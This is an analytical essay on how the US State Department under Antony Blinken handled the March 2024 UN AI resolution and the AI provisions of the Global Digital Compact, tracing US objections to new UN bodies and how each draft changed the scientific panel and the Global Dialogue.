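# The US State Department under Antony Blinken and the AI provisions of the UN Global Digital Compact

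## The Compact, the State Department and the March 2024 resolution

The Global Digital Compact ("the Compact") is a non-binding agreement among UN member states on how to develop and govern digital technology. Governments adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the outcome document of the UN Summit of the Future. It covers internet access, data, human rights online and artificial intelligence. On AI, governments promised to create an independent scientific panel (the Scientific Panel) and a recurring meeting of governments and other interested parties (the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, or Global Dialogue). The US State Department, under Secretary of State Antony Blinken, negotiated the Compact for the United States. In March 2024 the department had steered its own AI resolution through the UN General Assembly, and American diplomats used that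 resolution when they argued about what the Compact should contain.

### Origins and legal status

The idea for the Compact goes back to the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, when member states pledged to improve digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres took up the pledge a year later in his report *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed a compact to "outline shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process, the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden became co-facilitators in October 2022, responsible for chairing the talks and drafting the text. Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later. The office of Guterres's technology envoy ran a public consultation until 30 April 2023. In May, Guterres published a policy brief with more specific ideas, including a high-level advisory body for AI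 and an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the Compact. The co-facilitators circulated a list of possible elements in February 2024, including the governance of AI and other emerging technologies, but governments did not begin negotiating a draft until April.

Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a group of about 38 experts, in October 2023 without waiting for the Compact (Lynch 2024, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, for the development news service Devex). The Advisory Body published an interim report that December.

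Neither the Compact nor the March 2024 resolution is a treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations with no legal force, though they do reflect the political consensus of the international community, as VOA (2024) put it in its report on the AI resolution. Consensus here means only that no state asked for a vote. A state that dislikes a paragraph can let the text through and then deliver an explanation of position, a statement of how it reads the text and what it does not accept.

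A government wary of new UN bodies would care about a few lines in a non-binding text because the General Assembly can do some things by resolution, without a treaty. It can set up subsidiary bodies, give the Secretary-General tasks and approve the UN's regular budget, to which every member must contribute. A government can agree to a sentence about trustworthy AI and then do nothing, but if it agrees to a sentence about a new panel, a further resolution can create that panel, with members and a secretariat.

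### The American officials

Blinken was Secretary of State from January 2021 to January 2025. In April 2022 the department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, later headed by Ambassador at Large Nathaniel Fick, to combine its work on cybersecurity, digital policy and international technology rules. The US Mission to the United Nations handled the work in New York. Its head, Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield, ran the campaign for the AI resolution. Chris Lu, the US representative for UN management and reform, oversaw the American side of the Compact negotiations, according to Lynch.

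Blinken's own recorded words are a small part of the US position on the Compact. Most of the detail comes from the Mission, department statements and unnamed officials who briefed reporters. The White House also spoke on AI at the UN.

### What the United States asked for in 2023

The United States set out its first full position on the Compact in an eleven-page written contribution to the consultation, which dealt mostly with the internet. US officials wanted a Compact of "shared principles" on human rights, connectivity, digital skills and an open internet, and they asked participants to be practical about how much one document could hold. They complained that the digital recommendations in *Our Common Agenda* "often represent specific solutions and not a broader framework", and that some were also problematic or unlikely to be accepted by every member state.

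The United States also consistently wanted the Compact to avoid duplicating other work. It asked that the Compact respect the mandates and limited resources of existing organisations, and named two UN specialised agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, whose work the Compact could build on. It wanted cybercrime and state conduct in cyberspace left out altogether because UN negotiators were already working on both.

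For follow-up, US officials pointed to two established processes:

- The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual UN-convened meeting at which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society discuss internet policy without negotiating binding decisions.
- The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a two-part UN summit, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, whose action plan for spreading the benefits of information technology UN agencies still carry out, with a twenty-year review by the General Assembly due in 2025.

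The United States called the IGF "the preeminent global body" for bringing all parties together on internet policy, and named it as a key forum for continuing the discussion of the Compact. It also wanted the Compact to fit the existing WSIS reviews. These positions reflected a preference for the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers, academics and civil society take part in governance alongside governments. The IGF already works this way, so a follow-up centred on it suited the United States. According to Lynch, China and like-minded states favour more government control.

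AI took up one section near the end of the United States submission. US officials listed benefits (growth, health) and a fairly long set of risks, from labour and privacy to national security and disinformation. They asked for a risk-based approach modelled on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their central idea was that an AI system's risk depends on the context in which people design, develop, deploy and use it. A language model would then need different precautions for drafting marketing copy than for sorting asylum claims. The officials also wanted the Compact to preserve the economic incentive to innovate and respect "a range of national and international approaches to governance".

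The United States did not propose a UN body for AI, nor did it explicitly argue against one. By Lynch's account, Guterres did not float the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency until that summer, so there was not yet much to argue against. Still, the United States had asked for principles, objected to specific solutions and warned repeatedly about duplication, which gave a fair indication of how it would receive a proposal for a new institution.

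### The March 2024 resolution

By the end of 2023 the United States had decided to bring AI to the General Assembly. When Thomas-Greenfield announced the effort in December, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) noted that rich countries that backed international AI principles had until then avoided the deeply divided UN as a forum for them. She wanted all governments to affirm that the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights apply to AI.

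The talks took more than three months and involved 120 countries, according to VOA. China was the hardest country to win over. Thomas-Greenfield had been seeking its support since December, diplomats told Axios' *Scoop* (2024). They also credited developing countries with new language on threats to jobs and on the need for electricity and broadband. The adopted text has a clause on labour markets but does not mention electricity or broadband by name; the nearest wording concerns "digital infrastructure connectivity" and "major structural impediments".

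The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) had 55 sponsors when the draft appeared on 11 March, including the United States but not China. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265. By then it had more than 120 sponsors (VOA reported 123), including China. Russia did not sponsor the resolution, but it did not force a vote.

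The resolution's official text, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024), applies only to AI "in the non-military domain". According to FedScoop's *UN passes first standalone AI resolution*, a senior administration official told reporters that the government had made "a purposeful choice" to leave out military uses because it wanted a resolution adopted by consensus, and that defence applications were being discussed elsewhere, including within the UN.

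The preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, oriented to sustainable development, responsible, and fully respectful of human rights and international law. These qualities apply throughout a system's life, from before design through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. The definition includes no threshold or test for deciding whether a system fails to meet it, which presumably made it easier for more than 120 governments to sponsor the resolution.

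The UN General Assembly's requests to states vary considerably in strength. UN drafters deliberately use "calls upon" for firmer requests than "encourages" or "invites", and the Assembly uses it for two requests here. The first is for states to help developing countries gain access to AI through training, financing and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The second is for states to refrain from using, or stop using, AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This second request is about the closest the text comes to a prohibition, and it leaves each state to judge its own systems.

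Most of the resolution's AI safety measures come under the weaker verb, "encourages", in a list of seventeen items that states are to pursue "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. They include testing before deployment, channels for reporting flaws and incidents, watermarks or labels for AI-generated content, protection of personal data, checks for bias, human oversight of automated decisions, and support for workers whom AI may displace. The wording on pre-deployment testing is especially soft, as the Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI by "encouraging effective measures". The U.S. State Department's *United Nations General Assembly Adopts by Consensus U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024) shortened this to "Testing AI systems prior to deployment and use", which sounds more like a commitment than the resolution's own wording does.

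The passages on the UN itself matter most for the later dispute. The UN General Assembly called on UN agencies to keep improving their response to AI "within their respective mandates and resources", wording that points to existing bodies working within their current roles. It acknowledged that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and that developing countries need a real part in the deliberations. It also looked forward to a global digital compact and the 2025 WSIS review. In the preamble, it took note of the Advisory Body and its interim report and looked forward to the final one.

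In the resolution, the Assembly did not create a new body, open a treaty negotiation or ask the Secretary-General for a follow-up report, but it did not rule these out either. It welcomed in advance both the compact, which nobody had yet drafted, and the final report of a group assigned to propose international arrangements for AI. Diplomats could cite those lines to support new institutions or cite the phrase "respective mandates and resources" to oppose them.

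### What Blinken and his department said it was for

In an Associated Press story carried by The Durango Herald, Blinken called the resolution "a landmark effort and a first-of-its-kind global approach" to developing and using AI. TVP World's *First global AI resolution adopted by UN* (2024) reproduced a social media post in which he wrote that UN member states had spoken "with one voice" and that the United States was working to direct emerging technologies at the world's most pressing problems.

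Blinken had a different emphasis earlier that week at the Third Summit for Democracy in South Korea, where he argued that democracies should lead in AI innovation so that they could also lead "in setting the norms, the standards, the rules" for its use, as quoted in VOA's *Promoting the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. He accused some governments of using facial recognition and bots to watch their own citizens and harass journalists. The two positions are compatible if democracies write the rules and then persuade everyone else to endorse them. The resolution roughly followed that sequence, since the United States wrote the first draft and China had become a sponsor by the end. This suggests that Blinken valued the General Assembly more as a place to gather support for norms than as the place to create them.

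Thomas-Greenfield made the development case when she introduced the text. She told the Assembly that AI was already helping doctors detect disease and scientists predict floods and hurricanes, and that governments had to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) described the resolution as establishing principles for the deployment and use of AI.

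The U.S. State Department presented the March 2024 resolution as the product of work done mostly outside the UN. The forerunners it named were the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the G20 and OECD principles on AI, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative. It also tied the resolution to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for wider international engagement. As evidence of American commitment, it cited Blinken's September 2023 announcement of plans, still to be worked out with Congress, for $15 million in aid for the responsible use and governance of AI, among other objectives. That sum is modest given that the resolution urges the mobilisation of finance for developing countries.

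The U.S. State Department left open what should come next. It said global consensus "lays the groundwork" for later work on AI between governments, expressly including work at the UN. Lynch quoted another formulation, in which the resolution would serve as a foundation for "existing and future UN initiatives". Neither phrase excludes a new panel or forum, and officials elsewhere could reasonably have taken "future UN initiatives" to include the Compact, which was then in preparation.

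The day before the vote, an unnamed US official confirmed to Defense One (2024) that future UN work on AI policy and standards would take place in the ITU and UNESCO, the two agencies the United States had singled out in its 2023 submission. Within five weeks of the vote, the United States was telling other governments in a confidential paper not to read the resolution as a call for new UN agencies.

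## Spring 2024: the US case against new UN bodies for AI, and the replies

On 25 March 2024, four days after the General Assembly adopted the American resolution, the Advisory Body briefed member states on the institutions it wanted for AI. Lynch, who saw a copy of the presentation, listed six:

- a scientific panel that would report every six months and give governments early warning of new risks
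- a high-level contact group that would meet once a year to discuss AI governance
- a technical forum outside the UN for harmonising AI standards
- an international public-private partnership for training and technology sharing in developing countries
- a global fund with $10 billion in start-up money
- a "small, agile" AI office in the UN Secretariat to prepare the rest

The experts conceded that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor and verify the peaceful use of AI was premature, and set the idea aside for the time being. Their proposed $10 billion fund was still a hundred times the size of the one in the Compact's first draft a week later, which asked for $100 million in voluntary contributions. The $10 billion figure is a little uncertain, since Lynch (2024), in *Who will control the internet?*, put the experts' initial request at $1 billion.

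Press reports also differ on the size of the Advisory Body. In April Lynch wrote that Guterres had appointed some 38 experts in December, while Capacity Media's *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development* gives "some 32". The official list, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names, including Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, which probably explains the count of 38. The list is dated 26 October 2023, and the interim report came out in December. The members included executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three Americans, two Chinese academics and a Russian one, all serving in a personal capacity.

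### The confidential US paper

On 25 April Lynch reported that the United States had answered these proposals in a confidential paper for other governments at the UN. His reporting is the only public source for the paper. He quoted it at length but did not name the officials who wrote it, and nothing in the quoted passages ties it to Blinken personally.

US officials first argued that nobody had established a gap in the work of existing UN agencies. They wrote that new governance mechanisms would be premature without "a clearer understanding and fulsome consensus" on where those agencies fell short, and that "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms are premature." It is reasonable to ask for evidence of a gap before creating something to fill it, but requiring consensus sets a much higher bar, because any government that preferred the status quo, including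 the United States, could withhold its agreement indefinitely.

The officials also argued that much of the work was already under way. They said the UN Development Programme (UNDP), UNESCO and the ITU were helping countries build AI capacity, and suggested that the Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food security and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and forecasting. The United States and other delegations thought a UN forum on AI governance might duplicate the WSIS process and the IGF. Diplomats told Lynch that the ITU and UNESCO, which had an interest in protecting their own roles, agreed with the general point and felt they were already doing what Gill proposed. The food and weather examples are weaker, because each concerns the use of AI in one field and neither agency has an obvious role in examining how a company tests a general-purpose model before releasing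 it.

The officials warned that members of the scientific panel "may find it difficult to achieve 'consensus' on the technical aspects of AI", which would make the panel "potentially counterproductive". They did not specify the harm in the quoted passage, but presumably they feared that a public split among UN-appointed experts would make agreement between governments harder, or that members would reach a scientific finding by bargaining.

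A fourth argument was about who should take part in international AI talks. US officials wanted to hear from companies, scientists, engineers and civil society, and they wrote that the talks "should not necessarily be centralized in the U.N. system", which did not entirely rule out centralizing them there.

Finally, they told other governments how to read the March resolution. They accepted that it gave the UN a unique role in achieving consensus on AI, but denied that it put the UN at the centre of international work on AI. They also said that no one should misread it "as identifying gaps and calling for new functions" for new agencies. This reading is correct, though the Assembly had not ruled out new bodies either.

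### What US officials said in public

Lu was milder, telling Lynch that the United States was "actively reviewing" the AI proposals to make sure that they strengthened existing UN bodies and did not duplicate them. At the first discussion of the draft Compact on 5 April, the American speaker, evidently Lu, called the text "impressive" and asked that recommendations for UN governance of AI rest on "rigorous analysis". Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), an automatic transcript and not an official record, also has him saying that "we should explore how to better support existing UN mechanisms and entities". The same sentence appears in the confidential paper, and the speech and the paper were clearly versions of one brief. In public the United States allowed that a new body might pass the analysis, but it told governments privately that it was too early to propose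 one.

In May the State Department gave its wider reasoning in its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*. Blinken signed the preface, which is about "digital solidarity", the department's term for mutual help among countries that use technology in ways that respect rights. In the preface, he wrote of "rallying coalitions of governments, businesses, and civil society" and did not mention the UN or the Compact.

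In the body of the strategy, officials wrote more bluntly that Russia and China use forums like the UN to appeal to developing countries and "advance an authoritarian agenda". The officials accused China in particular of trying to redefine "democracy" and "human rights", including through its input to the Compact. These accusations don't appear in the quoted parts of the confidential paper, where the objections are about gaps, duplication and process. Officials may have avoided saying, in a paper meant for many governments, that some of those governments would misuse a new UN body, but that worry helps explain why the United States objected to so much at once.

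The strategy also shows which forums the department preferred. Its list of forums for managing AI risk begins with the G7, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the OECD, and ends with the UN and UNESCO. The department was trying to recruit more countries and companies to the G7's code of conduct. Fick had described the same approach to senators in November 2023. He said the United States was working "with our closest partners to advance our shared views on AI policy" and put the UN last in his list of multilateral venues, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

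### The case for the UN

The UN AI Advisory Body's main complaint was about this way of working. In its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), it admitted that the UN "holds no panacea" and credited the G7, the OECD and others. But it argued that a small number of companies in an even smaller number of states were developing AI, while AI's effects crossed every border. It said communities in the global South had been "largely missing" from the discussions, and that the UN was the natural place to bring them in because it had "unique legitimacy as a body with universal membership". Lynch reported that the UN leadership was thought to hold a similar view.

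The final version of the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, from September 2024, counted which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, about three in five UN members, were party to none. Most of those 118 were in the global South. The count depends on which initiatives the experts picked, and a country can join a declaration without having influence over it. Still, another choice of initiatives would probably also leave many countries out.

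The public parts of the American paper contain no real answer to this. When US officials asked to hear from "all stakeholders", they meant different kinds of participant, such as companies and engineers, whereas the Advisory Body meant different countries. A forum can include many kinds of participant and still represent few countries, and a finance or technology ministry in a poor country gains little from the presence of more American companies.

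The final report also contains replies to the narrower US arguments, though it came five months too late for the spring debate:

| US argument in April 2024 | The Advisory Body's answer in September 2024 |
|---|---|
| No agreed gap in what UN agencies can do | Many UN bodies touch on AI, but each has a specific mandate and none covers it comprehensively |
| A scientific panel may not reach consensus | The panel would identify where scientists agree and where more research is needed |
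| New bodies would duplicate existing work | The panel would work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and a small UN office would draw on existing agencies |
| AI talks should not be centralised in the UN | A networked approach, with no international AI agency for now |

The reply on consensus is the most convincing, because a panel that reports the state of knowledge does not need its members to agree. It can record their disagreement as a finding. The reply on duplication is less convincing. Promises of partnership are easy to write into a mandate, and the experts still wanted seven new arrangements, including an office close to the Secretary-General.

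### China, developing countries and American allies

China's delegate told the 5 April meeting that the UN should be "the main channel for global AI governance". Four days later, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu gave Gill a similar message in person, though in the English account from the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2024) the UN is only "a main channel". China's delegate also wanted member states to drive the process, which would give a smaller role to the companies and engineers the United States wanted involved.

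Many governments found China's argument attractive. In *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024), Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council summarised it as the claim that the United States wants to preserve its technological dominance and keep the benefits, while China offers to include everyone. American restrictions on exports of advanced chips made the charge easier to believe and gave China a direct interest in making it. That spring China circulated its own draft resolution on AI, which gave the UN "a central role" in cooperation on capacity-building, criticised sanctions and did not mention human rights. US and European delegates called it unbalanced. A State Department spokesperson replied that the March resolution had already dealt with capacity-building, the digital divide and human rights.

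Developing countries were more cautious about new bodies than China's rhetoric suggests. The G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 states, asked for "a leading role for the UN in AI governance" and called the draft's AI proposals a good basis. In the same statement, they said governments should consider new entities only if these filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements, because of the cost and the UN's shortage of cash. (The automatic transcript from Digital Watch has "already" instead of "only", which reverses the meaning.) Singapore, speaking for a group of small states, supported building on the Advisory Body's work and wanted to keep the AI section open until the final report.

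Several US partners also had doubts at the 5 April meeting. The European Union said it did not support new entities that duplicated or eroded existing ones, and asked what the proposed structures would add and cost. Japan wanted to match the Compact's commitments to existing institutions before considering new ones. Switzerland asked for "an in-depth gap analysis" as the basis for deciding how to carry out the functions the Advisory Body had identified.

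The United States was one of many asking whether the UN needed new bodies. It was more unusual in telling governments that every such proposal was premature, and in refusing to treat the UN as the centre of the work. The Swiss request would have advanced the discussion, because somebody could have done the analysis and reported back. In the quoted parts of its paper, the United States did not say who should do the analysis or by when.

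### Civil society and industry

Many critics outside government shared the American worry about state control. Lynch reported that a coalition of civil society groups had written in an informal paper that authoritarian efforts to undo the multistakeholder model were "finding new life" through the Compact. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council thought governance functions were being concentrated in the Secretary-General's own office. In July more than 30 internet pioneers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, warned Guterres and Gill that some proposals "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". Their letter was mainly about the internet, where engineers already ran a working system that governments could damage. AI had no comparable system to protect, so their argument applies to it only in part.

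Not all of these critics reached the American conclusion. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on freedom of expression, told Lynch that a UN clearing house for AI science was "not a terrible idea", but he worried that moving more decisions to UN headquarters would put states in charge of them. Another civil society group, Global Partners Digital, welcomed the Advisory Body's work in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) as a possible opening for the UN to lead coordination in a "fractured" field.

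Industry stayed closer to the US position. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, told the co-facilitators in August to avoid new governance bodies that risked duplicating existing work. It did not ask them to delete the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, but it wanted both to fit with existing processes and give outside stakeholders a meaningful role.

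The American case also had defenders outside the negotiations. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a later Brookings essay, called efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a fast-changing technology, and argued that many decentralised efforts would adapt better.

### Norms without institutions

It was consistent in principle for the United States to use the General Assembly to set norms for AI while opposing new UN institutions for it. A government can want everyone to endorse a set of principles and still prefer that specialised agencies carry them out, since a new body costs money and its supporters will usually want to expand it. The United States had taken this position since its 2023 submission, so it did not invent the objection to block the Advisory Body.

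American officials did not apply the rule evenly. In its May strategy, the State Department promoted a US-backed "Program of Action" on cybersecurity as "a future permanent mechanism" at the UN. On 5 April the American speaker was open to a new UN advisory service on digital human rights, which Japan and China both later proposed to delete from the Compact. The United States could accept new UN mechanisms when it liked their purpose and expected a say in their design. That is normal for a government, but it makes the blanket objection that new bodies were "premature" look more like a judgement about these particular proposals, and about who would control them, than a principle about evidence.

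The strategy also undercuts two of the paper's arguments. In it, the department wrote that with AI "we will not have the luxury of time", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to wait for full agreement on gaps. It also described cooperation between the American and British AI safety institutes as a first step towards "global consensus on the scientific underpinnings of AI safety". If two governments could begin to build that consensus, the difficulty of reaching it was a weak reason to oppose a panel with wider membership. The department could reply that close allies would work faster and more honestly than a body open to every state. That may well be right, but it is an argument for starting small, and the 118 countries would still have to wait for conclusions reached by others.

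The State Department warned in the strategy that without American leadership in international forums, adversaries might "fill the void". By that logic, the United States also had a tactical reason to help design the new UN bodies for AI, since a majority of states could create them even if it objected.

The United States backed China's resolution once China had added language on human rights, dropped the criticism of sanctions and amended the clause on a central UN role in AI governance. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 1 July, with more than 140 sponsors. Three weeks later Lynch reported that governments negotiating the Compact had agreed to a scientific panel and a global policy dialogue, though a diplomat told him that both were still being "heavily litigated" in the draft.

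## April to September 2024: how the AI provisions were drafted and what they say

At a meeting on 29 February 2024, the Swedish co-facilitator told governments that the Compact's AI chapter was on hold pending other UN discussions, according to an automatically generated report from Digital Watch. She presumably meant the talks on the American resolution, which the General Assembly adopted three weeks later. The co-facilitators circulated the first full text, called the zero draft, on 1 April. They followed it with four revisions (Rev.1 to Rev.4) and, on 6 September, a lightly edited final draft. Over those five months, governments kept both new AI bodies but removed most of the detail about what they would do.

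### From the zero draft to Rev.3

The zero draft was the most ambitious version. In Digital Watch's copy, governments recognise "the central role of the UN in supporting international AI governance" and undertake to "establish the foundations" for it. The panel would have reported every six months, given early warning of risks where necessary, and helped develop common definitions and methods of assessment. The co-facilitators planned the annual dialogue mainly for experts. People from companies, universities, engineering and civil society would meet officials from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and would promote standards developed through the AI safety summits. That design relied on institutions the United States and its allies had recently created, so parts of the zero draft were acceptable to Washington.

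IISD (2024) reported that the co-facilitators based Rev.1, dated 15 May, on governments' spoken and written comments. They dropped the language about foundations, so the Compact would now advance AI governance "in ways that complement" the efforts of other international bodies, regions, countries and industry. They also widened the panel's subject to include other emerging technologies. In the largest change, listed in Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024), they replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group on AI Governance. Its members would be government officials responsible for AI safety and governance, who would meet once a year alongside major UN conferences. Companies and civil society would take part only through activities around the group, such as the ITU's annual AI for Good Summit. The idea probably came from the Advisory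 Body, which had proposed a contact group in March.

The co-facilitators dropped the contact group after six weeks. In Rev.2, on 26 June, they restored the dialogue, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) noted, but not its original membership. The dialogue in Rev.2 "brings together Member States", and everyone else supplies "inputs". The co-facilitators limited the panel to AI again and removed its work on common definitions. They added a duty to publish annual reports and a requirement for "balanced geographic representation". They also changed one of the Compact's stated aims for AI from promoting scientific "consensus" to promoting scientific "understanding".

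The co-facilitators made the deepest cuts in Rev.3. In the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, the panel has no set reports, the dialogue is no longer annual and the fund is gone. The co-facilitators also deleted "safety standards as well as risk management" from the aims, leaving governments to share best practices and promote common understanding. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, compared the two drafts and concluded that every change to the panel and dialogue removed precision or scope. This slightly overstates the cuts, because Rev.3 also restored "all relevant stakeholders" as participants in the dialogue and asked the panel to assess opportunities as well as risks.

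| | Zero draft (1 April) | Rev.1 (15 May) | Rev.2 (26 June) | Rev.3 (July) | Adopted text (22 September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN's role in governance | "central" | "vital" | "critical" | "important" | "important" |
| Panel | Reports every six months, with early warning | Also covers other emerging technologies; reports at no fixed interval | AI only; annual reports | No reporting duty | No reporting duty; "Independent" added to its name |
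| Dialogue | Annual, mainly for experts | Annual contact group of government officials | Annual dialogue of member states, with input from others | Governments and all stakeholders; no set frequency | As in Rev.3, but with no link to the panel |
| Fund | $100 million target for launch in 2025 | $100 million "initial amount" | A fund with no sum attached | Invitation to develop financing options | Request for voluntary financing options |
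| Coordinating office | Dedicated office in the Secretariat | Office built on that of the technology envoy | Commitment to an office, described as "lean" | Request for a proposal | Request for a proposal |

The UN's role did not decline quite as steadily as the adjectives for it suggest. The UN was to support AI governance in the zero draft, support and facilitate it in Rev.1, and enable and support it in Rev.2. In Rev.3 the co-facilitators weakened the adjective to "important" but also gave the UN a part in "shaping" governance, which is arguably a bigger job than supporting it.

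### The adopted AI paragraphs

The AI section of the adopted Compact runs from paragraph 50 to 63. Governments begin by agreeing on a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach". They want full and equal representation of all countries and meaningful participation by all stakeholders, which covers both the Advisory Body's idea of inclusion and the American one. They promise to respect international law, including human rights law, and to take into account UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which the zero draft would have committed them to "adhere" to. They also mention local languages, jobs and the environment.

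In paragraph 54 governments recognise the UN's "important role", and call for an approach to governance that is agile, multidisciplinary and open to many kinds of participant. Paragraph 55 has four aims:

- to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it
- to make different countries' approaches to governance compatible
- to help developing countries build, use and govern AI
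- to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight"

The panel clearly serves the first aim and the dialogue could serve the second. Governments assigned no new body to the other two.

Paragraph 56, in the numbering used in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, contains the two institutional commitments. Under 56(a), governments will establish the Scientific Panel "within the United Nations" to improve scientific understanding of AI by assessing the evidence on its effects, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing research networks and initiatives. This suggests a body that reviews other people's research, as the UN's climate panel does. It has no power to inspect a company or test a model. Governments did not specify how many members it would have, who would choose them, how often they would report or who would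 pay. They called the panel independent without explaining what would protect its independence. This is a gap because the same sentence requires geographic balance, and governments usually like to control such appointments.

Under paragraph 56(b), governments will start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance "in the margins of existing relevant United Nations conferences and meetings". Delegates would discuss AI at an event they were already attending, so the UN would not have to organise a separate summit. Governments did not specify how often the dialogue would take place or require it to produce a declaration or other outcome.

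They left nearly all of this to later talks. In paragraph 57 they ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators during the session that had just begun, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to work out the terms of reference and working arrangements for both bodies through negotiations between governments and consultations with others. The Assembly would then have to adopt the result. A government that disliked the panel could therefore accept paragraph 56 and still have a second chance to limit the panel. I suspect this mattered a good deal to the sceptics, but none of them publicly gave it as a reason during the drafting.

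In the remaining paragraphs, governments call on standards organisations to work together, encourage partnerships that widen access to open models, training data and computing power, and promise to use existing UN mechanisms to help developing countries build AI capacity. In paragraph 63 they ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and submit them to the Assembly within the session. He must take into account the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund, but governments did not agree to create one.

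The Compact covers the office in its follow-up section, not its AI section. Governments asked the Secretary-General to consult them and then propose an office, rather than establishing one in the Compact. It would absorb the activities and resources of his technology envoy's office and coordinate digital work across the UN. The proposal had to cover the office's functions, structure, location, staffing, funding and mandate renewal. The wording implies that there will be an office of some kind, but it would work on digital cooperation in general, not only AI. In the same section, governments agreed to build on the IGF and the WSIS process, as the United States had asked in 2023, and to hold a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in 2027.

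### Comparison with the March resolution

The Compact and the March 2024 resolution use much of the same vocabulary. In both, governments call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, link it to sustainable development and ask UN agencies to act within their existing mandates.

Both also exclude military uses. In the zero draft, the only such limit in the AI section was a reference to standards on "non-military AI safety". The co-facilitators added the phrase "in the non-military domain" in several places in Rev.2, and in Rev.3 they moved it to paragraph 4, where it limits the entire Compact. Alexander (2024), of American University, sent Rev.4 to an internet governance mailing list, where the exclusion puzzled members. One asked whether it would cover intelligence work or the use of force against civilians during unrest. The Compact has no definition that settles this, so a government could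 try to argue that its army's surveillance system falls outside the human rights commitments.

The March resolution goes further than the Compact on how states and companies should behave. GZERO Media's *The UN's AI resolution* highlighted its call to "refrain from or cease" the use of certain AI systems on human rights grounds. The Compact's AI section has no equivalent call and no list of measures such as testing before deployment or channels for reporting incidents. The Compact does ask companies for labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, but in its section on information integrity.

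In the Compact, governments committed in September to creating two bodies and set a procedure for doing so. The Assembly had neither created nor promised any in March.

China's July resolution on AI capacity-building (78/311) urged governments to bridge the AI divide between rich and poor countries and to use AI for development. Paragraphs 60 to 62 of the Compact cover many of the same topics.

The AI section cites neither the American resolution nor the Chinese one. Surasky, who swapped the two resolutions' numbers, found the same omission in Rev.3 incredible. The drafters may have left both out because that was the easiest way to avoid ranking one above the other.

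### Which changes match American requests

No public copy appears to exist of any amendment the United States proposed to the AI paragraphs, so the evidence for US influence is indirect. It consists of what US officials asked for in 2023 and in April 2024, what changed afterwards, and who else wanted the same changes.

The edit that most clearly matches US wording replaced "consensus" with "understanding". In their confidential April paper, US officials had doubted that a panel could reach consensus on technical questions, and two months later the co-facilitators removed the word from the Compact's scientific aim. But the Advisory Body also came to describe a panel that would report where scientists disagreed, so supporters of the panel had their own reason to prefer "understanding".

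American pressure seems more likely in the case of the UN's "central" role. US officials had denied that the UN was at the centre of international work on AI, and the co-facilitators dropped the word within six weeks of the zero draft. Lynch reported that the United States also won a change to a similar clause in China's resolution, so it evidently cared about the word. But the European Union, Japan and Switzerland had also questioned the need for new UN structures, and co-facilitators seeking consensus would have had to weaken the wording whichever of these governments complained.

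The phrase "risk-based approach" is a smaller example. The United States had asked for such an approach in 2023. The phrase was missing from the AI section of the zero draft but appeared in Rev.1. The European Union could as easily have requested it, since its AI law sorts systems by risk.

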